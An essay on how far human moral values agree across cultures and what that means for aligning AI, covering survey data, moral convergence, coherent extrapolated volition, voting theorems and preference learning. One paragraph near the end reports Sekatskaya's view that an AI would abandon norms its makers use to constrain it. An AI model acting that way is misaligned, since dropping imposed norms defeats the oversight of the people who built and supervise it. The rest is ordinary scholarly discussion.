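For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, how a chatbot should behave. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models already in use. Many of the conversations were about subjects such as abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored each answer.

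Participants agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 on average, and most people gave similar ratings. They agreed much less about whether a chatbot should reflect their values. The average rating for this was 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides. People also differed over which answers they preferred when they had asked the models the same question. One such question was whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked.

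No model satisfied a majority. In the American sample, the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four answers. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a single model to satisfy everyone. But each model would have had a 25% chance if people had chosen at random, so participants also agreed a fair amount. And people may have preferred an answer because it was longer, better informed or less preachy, which has little to do with fundamental morality. The measured features of style and refusal explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and nobody knows how much of the rest came from moral differences.

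PRISM also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the population as a whole was on average at least as satisfied as when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white Americans were less satisfied, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed. PRISM probably understates disagreement worldwide, because all the participants were English-speaking online workers, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated. The conversations also date from late 2023, so the rankings are weak evidence about today's models.

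### Common ground

For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly, and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 judgements they found, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where stealing openly could earn a person admiration because it showed he was not afraid of anyone.

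The anthropologists had not recorded a view on all seven behaviours in every society, but most of the behaviours appeared in most societies and in every region. Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to another 196 societies in *Moral universals* (2024), using software that counts words associated with each behaviour, and found much the same. Counting words is cruder than careful reading, but for the original 60 societies it agreed reasonably well with the earlier results.

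This agreement is impressive, but it is about very general principles. People on both sides of a war admire those who are brave and help their own group. Nearly everyone favours a fair division, partly because people can call a division fair whether the largest share goes to the person who worked hardest or the one who needs it most.

The trolley problem is a more specific test. In its "Switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In "Loop", the side track leads back to the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because the body of one person on the side track stops it. In "Footbridge", the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Intervening kills one person and saves five in all three versions, but in Loop and Footbridge the victim's death is the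 means of saving the others, and in Footbridge the bystander also has to use force against the victim.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers to all three versions from 70,000 people. On average, 81% would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. Switch was the most acceptable and Footbridge the least in every country, but overall support for sacrifice varied widely. People in the United States were much more willing to sacrifice one person than people in China or Japan, and Asian countries also differed a good deal among themselves. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of trolley problems in a Nicaraguan farming population, also found high support for sacrificing one person to save five, so this willingness is not limited to internet users in rich countries.

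### The same values in a different order

The agreement Curry found and the disagreement in the surveys can both be real, because people may share the same values but rank them differently when those values conflict.

Imagine two societies, the Valley and the Port. In the Valley, a farmer who falls ill depends on her relatives. In the Port, people trade with strangers and depend on contracts. In a survey, 95% of people in each society say family loyalty is important, and 95% say fairness is important, so by this measure the two societies have the same morality.

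A hospital manager in each place then needs an accountant. Her cousin scores 70 on the entrance test and a stranger scores 80. People in the Valley think a family tie should count for 20 points, so the manager there hires her cousin and the neighbours approve. People in the Port think it should count for 5, so they would call the same decision corrupt. Both societies would accept the cousin if the stranger led by less than 5 points, and both would insist on the stranger if he led by more than 20, so they disagree only when his lead is between 5 and 20 points.

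An AI system that screened job applicants in both places would have to give the family tie some weight, and an instruction to respect both family and fairness doesn't specify how much. A list of shared values can therefore help settle the easy cases, but most of the difficulty is in cases where different rankings of those values lead to different answers. In the trolley results too, people everywhere seem to care about both the number of deaths and how a person dies, but they give the two different weights.

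Some disagreements are about what is morally wrong or whom a moral rule protects, rather than how to rank shared values. Of the seven values on which countries moved furthest apart, six concern sex, marriage or death, and none of those six is on Curry's list of cooperative behaviours. Someone who believes that homosexuality is a sin sees a moral objection to it, while someone who thinks it matters no more than left-handedness sees none. Two people may also agree that killing the innocent is wrong but disagree about whether an embryo is one of the innocent. The parties can't resolve such disagreements by compromising on how much weight to give each value.

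### Disagreement inside countries

National averages can make countries look more united than they are. The Garden of Forking Paths, by Klaas, lists the share of people who told the World Values Survey that they would not want a gay neighbour: 4% in Britain, 13% in the United States, 69% in Ethiopia, 71% in China and 94% in Jordan. We can use these figures to calculate how often two people chosen at random would give different answers.

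| Two people chosen at random | Chance that they answer differently |
|---|---|
| Two Britons | 8% |
| A Briton and an American | 16% |
| A person from Ethiopia and one from China | 42% |
| Two Ethiopians | 43% |
| A Briton and a Jordanian | 90% |

An Ethiopian is about as likely to disagree with another Ethiopian as with someone from China. On the Footbridge problem, a country near the average of 51% is split almost evenly, so two people there would disagree about half the time. But nationality predicts a person's answer very well when opinions are as lopsided as they are in Britain and Jordan about having gay neighbours.

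Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement rose within some countries and fell within others, with no general trend. They also found that countries whose citizens agree with one another tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians, for example, largely agree that divorce and abortion are justifiable, which sets them apart from most of humanity. The averages for South Africa and India look more typical, partly because they combine very different views. Americans have become more divided about gun laws and some civic institutions, according to an analysis of 76 questions asked between 1972 and 2016, described in UCLA Anderson Review.

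An international project that gave each state one vote would therefore leave out much of the disagreement within countries. A delegate from a country divided 55 to 45 would speak for everyone in it. Some of the 45% might find it easier to form a coalition with people in a state that votes the other way than to agree with their own government.

### What surveys can miss

Survey answers can be hard to compare across languages and cultures. A word for "justifiable" might suggest "legal" in one language and "forgivable" in another, and people in some cultures avoid the ends of a rating scale. Awad and colleagues had their trolley problems translated into nine other languages and back again to catch mistakes. In the self-driving car study, the same three clusters appeared when the analysis included only people who had relied on the pictures and had not opened the written descriptions, so translation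 errors are unlikely to explain those clusters. No such check exists for a question about divorce.

Researchers on the World Values Survey try to interview a representative sample in each country, though they may miss groups such as indigenous peoples. The trolley study instead relied on volunteers who found its website. Of the roughly 20,000 who gave details about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% were college-educated, and most were fairly secular and left-wing. Young graduates in Cairo and Toronto may have more in common than the average Egyptian and the average Canadian, so online studies could easily understate disagreement between countries.

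People may also say what they think others want to hear. Only 3% of Americans told the World Values Survey that they would object to a neighbour of another race, and Klaas suspects the true figure is much higher. Social pressure may also have affected the trolley answers. Other experiments, mostly in the West, have found that people distrust someone who would sacrifice one person to save five. Awad and colleagues found that support for sacrifice was lower in countries where it is harder to replace lost friends, and they suggest that people there have more to lose by admitting an unpopular view. Some apparent moral disagreement between societies could therefore be a difference in what people can safely say.

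People also don't always act on what they say. Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) had participants choose between letting a machine shock five mice and pressing a button to shock one mouse instead. About 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would press the button, but 84% of those who thought the machine was real pressed it. No mouse received a shock. Participants' answers to trolley problems did not predict what they did when they thought the machine was real. In PRISM, too, the qualities that participants called important were only weakly related to the ones they rewarded when they rated real answers. A developer who trains a system on what people say they want may build something people don't like using, and may also miss agreement that shows only in what people do.

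### Where disagreement would matter most

Parties can work on a joint project without resolving many of their moral disagreements. For example, Australia and Pakistan can have different divorce laws, and an AI system can advise each couple under their own country's law. This works less well when a decision affects people or animals who had no say in the law, or when the system has to apply one policy everywhere.

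A superintelligence that planned the world's food supply, for example, would have to weigh the suffering of billions of chickens against the price of meat. Awad and colleagues found that people nearly everywhere would save a human before a pet, though more religious people felt this more strongly. But we can infer almost nothing from this about how much cheaper people think food would have to be to justify keeping a hen in a cage. Large cross-cultural studies have hardly asked about this trade-off, even though a powerful system could affect far more animals than people.

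Parties could disagree about religious authority as soon as a system begins to teach. Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* reports that countries have diverged on how important it is for children to learn religious beliefs. An AI tutor used by a billion children would have to respond when one asked whether her parents' religion was true. If it told her to ask her parents, some people would find that respectful and others would think it had failed her.

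Disagreement about individual liberty is dangerous because governments may want a superintelligence to help enforce their views. Suppose a country where homosexuality is a crime asks the system to identify gay citizens from their private messages. The system would have to comply if its rule were always to follow local law. A rule against helping to punish people for their sexuality would prevent this, but then a state where nine in ten people disapprove of homosexuality would share control of a system that refuses to enforce its laws.

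Abortion, suicide and euthanasia are among the seven values on which countries moved furthest apart, and they leave the least room for compromise. Under the local-law rule, a system would perform abortions where they are legal and refuse where they are illegal. People who believe that abortion kills a child would think the system was taking part in mass killing where it performed them, and people who believe that women have a right to abortion would think it was helping to violate that right where it refused. Both might accept the rule to keep the project going, but neither would consider it neutral.

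## Would the disagreement shrink if people knew more and thought longer?

Suppose Australians and Pakistanis learned every relevant fact about divorce, argued patiently for a thousand years, and still disagreed. Any project that included both countries would have to overrule one of them or find a compromise. But if a few decades of study would bring them to the same view, the project would need a system that people could still correct, and it would have to avoid locking in any moral view until both sides had finished thinking.

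Much of the dispute about collective development depends on whether the parties' moral views would converge if they had more information and reflected longer. Surveys can't settle this, because they record what people think now, under conditions that are far from ideal.

### Disagreements that better information could end

Moral disputes often involve a disagreement about facts. Two people may disagree about assisted dying because one expects families to press sick relatives into it and the other doesn't, and records from the countries that allow it could show who is right. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, accepts that much apparent moral disagreement may be of this sort. People also make reasoning mistakes that they would admit once someone pointed them out. Advanced AI could help with both kinds of error.

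Self-interest also distorts moral views. A factory owner may sincerely believe that nobody has a right to complain about the waste he puts in the river. If he lived downstream of someone else's factory, he might notice the arguments against that belief.

The philosopher Derek Parfit turned these points into a prediction in *On What Matters* (2011). He claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He did not expect them to agree about everything, since some moral questions may have no precise answer. As part of his evidence, he argued that the best versions of three theories, descended from Kant, the idea of a social contract and utilitarianism, support the same principles, although philosophers usually treat the theories as rivals.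 If people would still disagree deeply under these conditions, he said, it would be hard to believe that anyone can recognise moral truths.

His claim is hard to test because nobody has ever been in these ideal conditions, and a defender can explain away any remaining dissenter by saying that something must still be distorting his judgement. To make a testable prediction, the defender has to list the distortions before seeing the dissenter's conclusions. Most people would list fear, bribery and drunkenness, but only some would list a religious upbringing, which affects many of the questions on which countries disagree most.

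### Abolition, and agreement under pressure

The abolition of slavery is the usual example of convergence. Most large societies once permitted slavery, and no government now defends it. Slaveholders relied on false claims about the people they enslaved and profited from believing those claims, so better information and less self-interest seem to have changed people's minds.

But many countries abolished slavery or the slave trade under pressure from Britain, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. In 1850, British warships seized slave ships in Brazilian harbours, and Brazil passed an effective ban on the trade later that year. Agreement that begins with coercion can later become sincere. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

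Pressure does not explain why so many people in Britain turned against a slave trade that was making their country money. Abolition is therefore some evidence that argument can change moral views. But it is much weaker evidence than the number of countries involved suggests, because many of them, like voters in Condorcet's theorem who copy a leader, did not reach the conclusion independently.

The wider spread of liberal values has several possible explanations too. It may be partly luck. MacAskill and Moorhouse think modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal societies may also have done better economically, an advantage that could disappear once machines do all the work. History also naturally looks like progress to people whose values are its latest product. And many past reforms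 happened because the victims could protest or strike, which chickens can't do and digital minds designed never to complain couldn't do either.

### Disagreements that might survive

The case against convergence is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature, because one person thinks good what another thinks bad. Enoch notes in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* that many different arguments are now called "the argument from disagreement".

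J. L. Mackie gave the best-known modern version, the argument from relativity, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Scientists usually disagree because they lack evidence about something that exists regardless of what they think, but Mackie thought moral disagreement came from different ways of life. For example, people seem to approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than the other way round. He argued that this explains the variety of moral codes better than the idea that everyone perceives the same objective values but most people perceive them very badly.

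One reply is that societies apply the same general principles in different circumstances. A desert people might condemn a long bath as a waste of water, for example, while Norwegians would not object to it. Mackie answered that people rarely derive their judgements from general principles. They react to the act itself, and their reactions differ. This seems right about how people acquire their morality, but we can't infer from it what they would think after long reflection. A person may believe in monogamy only because her parents did, and later find good arguments for it or give it up.

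In a 2008 paper, the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for a real disagreement that would survive such reflection. They relied on work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on honour in the American South. In one experiment, an accomplice bumped into male students in a corridor and swore at them. Among the insulted students, the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in southerners and 33% in northerners. In another experiment, employers received a letter from a job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight, after the man had publicly taunted him about sleeping with his fiancée. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones. When the applicant admitted stealing cars instead, the two groups responded alike.

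Doris and Plakias tentatively argued that it is hard to find a factual error behind this difference. Northerners and southerners agree that the man was insulted and that somebody died. But they may disagree about what happens next. A southern employer might think that such a man is unlikely to kill again, or that someone who ignores an insult invites worse ones. The letters also measured sympathy towards an applicant, which is much weaker than a belief that he was right to fight. None of the employers had spent years reflecting on the ethics of honour.

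Nisbett and Cohen traced honour norms to deterrence. A herder whose animals are easy to steal, and who lives far from any sheriff, benefits from a reputation for violence. If that is the whole explanation, northerners and southerners may both care about security and have adapted to different conditions. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) rejects the deterrence theory and treats honour as a system for regulating contests over prestige. On this account the moral difference is deeper, which supports Doris and Plakias. The article nevertheless concludes that honour and liberal morality may each be valid in some contexts, because honour's principles remain appealing. That would preserve the idea of moral truth but would not solve the problem for a joint project, since two parties who are both right still have to decide what the system does.

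*The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) calls philosophers "convergentists" if they believe in moral truth, admit that some kinds of disagreement would count against it, and explain the observed disagreements in other ways. The honour studies show how hard it is to test those explanations. Researchers would have to remove every difference in factual belief and then see whether the moral difference remained, and nobody has done this.

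Even people with the same facts might reach different moral conclusions because they met the arguments in a different order. Suppose one woman first considers a child drowning in a pond. She decides that she must save a life whenever doing so requires little sacrifice, and comes to believe that she should always save as many lives as possible. Another first considers a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five. She decides that nobody may use a person in this way, and she resists any later argument based on the number of lives saved. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read such cases affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. With unlimited time, both women could consider the arguments in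 every order, but they would still need to decide which conviction to give up when two conflict.

### Asking a superintelligence to do the reflecting

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer, and act on that. He distinguishes a decision from a volition. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, so a friend who knew where the diamond was would not help him much by handing over box A.

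The system would apply this idea to everyone alive, roughly as follows.

1. It builds a model of each person's mind, detailed enough to predict how that person's wishes would change.
2. It estimates what the person would want if she knew more and thought faster.
3. It takes account of who she wishes she were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The system does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.
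4. It estimates how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together", since nobody develops values alone in a padded cell.
5. It checks how far to trust each result. "Spread" measures how unpredictable the person's wish is, "muddle" measures how much she contradicts herself, and "distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to her as she is now.
6. It acts where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, and leaves options open where they don't.

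The procedure is only a starting point. If the extrapolated wishes agreed on it, the system could replace the procedure with something else, such as a constitution, or shut itself down.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the system should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Two days after writing the essay, he already had doubts about building such rules in from the start, because a rule that requires compromise is very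 hard to remove by compromise.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, has a simpler example. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the system prevents that. People would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so the system doesn't intervene there. If the extrapolated wishes agreed on nothing, the programmers could try a few other reasonable definitions, but Yudkowsky insisted that they must not force an answer. If humanity doesn't want anything in this sense, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

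Parties who disagree about morality might accept this procedure before they know its results. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and neither would be satisfied with a figure halfway between, but both might accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence. Such an agreement could also prevent a race. Prinzing explains in *Friendly superintelligent AI* that if people expect the first superintelligence to serve goals that all humans share, they have less reason to cut corners on safety to build it first.

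Physicists, however, already agree on what counts as evidence. A believer who regards scripture as the highest authority may refuse a procedure that could treat her faith as something she would outgrow. Yudkowsky replies that if her scripture is true, people who knew more would come to see it. He imagines cautious programmers from al-Qaeda who accept the procedure because they expect it to show that the whole world would accept Islam. The reply works for believers who think that knowledge leads to faith, but not for those who think that faith comes from grace or obedience, or that clever people are especially good at arguing themselves out of it.

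### Objections to the proposal

Leaving options open isn't neutral, and neither is following local law on abortion. If the system let a terminally ill woman and her doctor decide whether to end her life, people who regard assisted dying as killing would say it had sided against them. The most serious moral disputes are about what other people may do, which makes them harder than the pizza case, where nobody minds much what strangers eat.

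The programmers would also have to choose the first definition of "knew more" and "thought faster", and this choice could determine the outcome. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final results, each best by its own standard. He is content with this as long as humanity ends up somewhere nice to live, but a party that would have got its way under another definition might not be. In a discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant calls it "literally false" that good futures have a "path-independent attractor-well". Another defends the idea, which implies that it shouldn't matter who does the job, and adds that the universe is big enough for people with different values to live differently. That helps with disagreements about how to live, but not about whether other people may, say, keep animals in cages.

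Humanity might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80% of people, even after extrapolation, are selfish and only 20% care about being good. The 80% might agree that anyone with enough computing power may create innocent minds and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. He calls this a real possibility but refuses to rule it out with a bill of rights, because he thinks if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. As a safeguard, he suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But the judge might reject a good future because it was strange. For example, an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been so shocked by interracial marriage that he regretted the abolition of slavery.

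A small minority can be dangerous as well. Arbital had suggested combining the extrapolated wishes through a kind of parliament in which people bargain, and one person chosen at random decides everything if the talks fail. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted an objection to this from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if all the other possible dictators would create heaven, the expected value of failed talks for a normal person is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so normal people would do better to give the 1% all the resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell. A different fallback would avoid this result, but someone has to choose the fallback before anyone can learn from the extrapolation what humanity wants.

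The procedure also starts from the wishes of living humans, so chimpanzees would get a say only if those humans granted them one. According to Arbital, animals would probably do well anyway, because a few people would care strongly about protecting them and hardly anyone would gain much by hurting them once a superintelligence could provide everything else. Prinzing would drop the extrapolation of wishes and instruct the system to love all persons equally. The moral disagreement then returns as a question about whether the word "person" covers fetuses and animals. If it does, the system might prevent abortions and meat-eating. Prinzing suggests leaving that question to the superintelligence.

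Yudkowsky no longer presents coherent extrapolated volition as a plan for the first superintelligence. According to Arbital, a project should first build a more limited system for some specific task, and its members might agree in advance to use coherent extrapolated volition as the target for their second system.

### Rich, free and still divided

MacAskill and Moorhouse think moral convergence is unlikely even in a future that went well, with enormous wealth, superintelligent advisers, and no extinction or early lock-in. They count it as convergence only if most people with power find the right moral view and also want to act on it.

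Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. As technology lets people get exactly what they want, their purposes may diverge. Someone who values only pleasure might aim for a state of pure bliss with hardly any wishes left in it, while someone who values satisfying wishes would see little point in that. A *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a similar split between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who hope that humanity will give way to worthy successors. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they can work together now, but they may disagree profoundly once they have succeeded.

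More reflection could even drive people apart. Two friends who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. In the essay's mathematical version, each person's views wander at random across a plane, and the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart on average. But the model assumes that reflection moves people's views at random, which is what the argument has to establish. If good arguments push people in the same direction, longer reflection could bring them together.

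Superintelligent advisers could run billions of reflections on a person's behalf, but she might not want the results. Politicians, for example, tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and then ask how to put it into practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection she would see no reason to favour her partner over anyone else, but who would probably still buy her partner a birthday present. Some conclusions may also be impossible to explain to a person as she is now, just as it would be hard to convince a Sumerian priest that online privacy matters. An adviser that could persuade her anyway might be manipulating her.

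Great wealth offers more hope, because most people get less and less from each extra unit they spend on themselves, while an altruist can always find someone else to help. Suppose a woman values spending *x* units on herself at 10√*x*, and values each unit she gives away at 1. She keeps 25 units, because she values any further unit more if she gives it away. With 100 units she gives away 75%, and with a million, more than 99.99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some effect of this kind, but they point out that selfish wishes can also be unlimited, since a person might always want more galaxies or more shrines to himself. They estimate that billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Generosity also wouldn't produce agreement, since two very generous people can have opposite ideas of what is good.

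After working through these arguments, MacAskill puts the expected value of a future in which humanity survives at 5% to 10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%. The figure is a personal judgement, and it assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. A failure to converge would matter much less to someone who would be happy with any peaceful and prosperous world.

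### Would a moral truth help?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, people who reason well have truths to converge on, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreement is more likely. But the truth might be so strange that few people want to act on it. Some philosophers hold that anyone who believes an act is wrong necessarily has some motive to avoid it. If so, people might avoid learning the truth, as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong and not care. In that case, everyone could know the truth and ignore it, as many people already ignore their belief that they should give more.

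Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. One simple version, subjectivism, treats a moral statement as a report of the speaker's own attitude. If Jane calls meat-eating wrong and Eric calls it permissible, both can be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a common objection, that this makes a real disagreement look merely apparent. On either account, Jane and Eric would still conflict in a joint project, because Jane wants the system to stop producing meat and Eric doesn't.

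MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason for different people to end up with exactly the same values if there is no moral truth. Even two utilitarians who both want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. Shared human nature is too vague to settle such questions. They find the common middle position, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, less plausible than either extreme. But they may be demanding more agreement than most parties need. People with roughly similar values can often run a hospital together, and exact agreement matters mainly to someone who thinks a small error in values would waste most of the universe.

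A party that expects no convergence may be tempted to seize power, since it expects that nobody else will ever promote its values. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an ordinary person could do more good by acting as if convergence were possible, because even if she multiplied her share of world power a hundredfold, she might secure only a millionth of what she wanted. They add that this argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful, who could include the head of an AI company or of a large state.

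Even if moral realism is true, a machine might not find the moral truth. Some mathematical truths remain unproved, and moral truths could be just as hard to reach. And if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a superintelligence could discover what is good without wanting to bring it about. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) calls the hopeful case, in which an AI discovers the same moral values as people and adopts them, "natural alignment". She thinks this is possible only if people don't force the AI to obey, because she expects an AI to abandon norms that its makers use to suppress it.

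If a superintelligence announced that assisted dying is wrong everywhere, parties who already thought so would call this a discovery, and the others would suspect a fault in its training. If it gave an argument that people could follow, they could judge it as they would a philosopher's. If they could not follow the argument, they would have to decide whether to trust the superintelligence, and no experiment could show whether it was right.

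## Can conflicting values be combined into one set of instructions?

Parties who still disagree, and don't trust a machine to settle the matter, could keep their own views and combine them by a rule, as voters do in an election. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a cluster of views about alignment, including the view that a system serving several people should satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, goes back to the eighteenth century, and some of its best-known results are proofs that no rule has every property one might want.

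### Three states and three answers

Suppose three states with equal votes must decide how a shared system answers the terminally ill woman who asks about assisted dying. The system can explain her options (A), refer her to a doctor without discussing them (B), or urge her not to choose assisted dying (C).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | A: explain | B: refer | C: discourage |
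| State 2 | B: refer | C: discourage | A: explain |
| State 3 | C: discourage | A: explain | B: refer |

State 3 wants the system to argue against assisted dying. If it won't, State 3 would rather the system give the patient an open explanation than send her to a doctor who might simply arrange her death.

States 1 and 3 prefer A to B, States 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and States 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority preference is circular. Whichever option the system chooses, two of the three states would prefer the same alternative.

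The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The states could break the cycle by voting in stages, but then the order of the votes determines the result, so the official who sets the order can choose the winner. If the states first choose between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with C and A, C wins and then loses to B.

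Cycles may be uncommon. If each state picked one of the six possible rankings at random, a cycle would appear in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%. Real rankings aren't random, so they may produce cycles more or less often. But a superintelligence would face many contested questions, and the parties could not tell in advance which would produce a cycle.

### What the theorems rule out

One might hope that a cleverer rule would do better than majority voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule has to give up something. He considered rules that take each party's ranking of three or more options and return one ranking for the whole group, and he set five conditions:

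- The rule works whatever rankings the parties submit.
- It returns a complete and consistent ranking. If it puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- If every party prefers A to B, the group's ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how the parties order those two, and not on where they put C. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
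- No party is a dictator, whose preferences become the group's whatever the others want.

No rule meets all five conditions, but many meet four. Majority voting fails only the consistency condition, as the three states discovered. A dictatorship fails only the condition that rules out dictators. A rule that always returned alphabetical order would fail only the condition about unanimous preferences. Systems that award points for each place in a ranking fail the independence condition.

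Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule can guarantee all five conditions for every possible combination of rankings. For many combinations, majority voting works well. Fairness is also not part of the theorem. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, infer from it that no debate protocol can guarantee a collectively fair outcome. This conclusion is too strong, because people who debate may change their rankings, and they may reach a fair result by a process that breaks one of Arrow's conditions. The paper's own experiment suggests that debate can produce a fair result. Two AI agents debated for three rounds how to share scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One agent followed an ethical framework, and the other had either no such guidance or instructions to favour certain demographic groups. The final allocation could meet standards of fairness that neither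 agent would have met alone.

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from the parties' rankings. If a rule doesn't use chance, accepts any rankings, and allows at least three options to win, then either one party is a dictator or some party can sometimes get a result it likes better by misreporting its ranking.

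The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not show that lying usually helps, or that people will do it. To benefit from lying, a party has to know roughly how the others will vote. One respondent in a survey of a million seldom knows this and would hardly affect the result anyway. A dozen governments with intelligence services would know a good deal about one another's intentions, so the theorem matters more in practice for a joint project run by states than for a public consultation.

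### Training as an election

Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback also combine people's views, often without choosing a voting rule. They fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that all the comparisons were made by a single, slightly inconsistent judge, who picks the higher-scoring answer more reliably when the gap between the two scores is larger. If half the raters love an answer and half hate it, the model treats their disagreement as one judge's indecision.

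In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this method ranks the answers in the same order as a Borda count, which is a points system for voting. With three options, each voter gives two points to her favourite, one to her second choice and none to her last.

Suppose 55% of raters rank the answers to the dying woman A, B, C, as State 1 does, and 45% rank them B, C, A, as State 2 does. The average scores are:

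- A: 0.55 × 2 = 1.10
- B: 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45
- C: 0.45 × 1 = 0.45

So B wins, and the system refers her to a doctor, although a majority of raters prefer A to B.

Nobody in this process counts points, but A's 55% win rates against B and C add up to 1.10, which is its Borda score. The best-fitting scores make each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. B must score much higher than C because everybody prefers it to C, and each answer can have only one score. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted model predicts that people will choose B over A about 63% of the time, but only 45% do.

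The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen evenly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so a Borda count describes the method's tendency and may not match a particular chatbot's behaviour.

Whether this result is a fault depends on what the parties want from the rule. The majority can reasonably complain that its favourite lost to an answer most raters like less. The outcome also depends on C, which nobody ranked first. If the developer had left C out, A would have won by 55 to 45, so whoever chooses which answers the raters see can change the winner without changing anyone's mind. But 45% of raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so people who have to share one system might reasonably prefer B.

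Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where the method does harm. A company trains a chatbot to advise school students on university admissions. Most of the students come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income American students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they badly need. The average benefit would have been higher if the chatbot had mentioned the grant, but the comparisons record only which answer students preferred, not how much the choice mattered to them.

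The paper notes that a Borda count tends to give extreme preferences too little weight, compared with an average of everyone's benefit. That is bad for the poorer students, but in other cases it may be a useful protection, because a faction that passionately wants to persecute its neighbours should perhaps get no extra weight for its passion.

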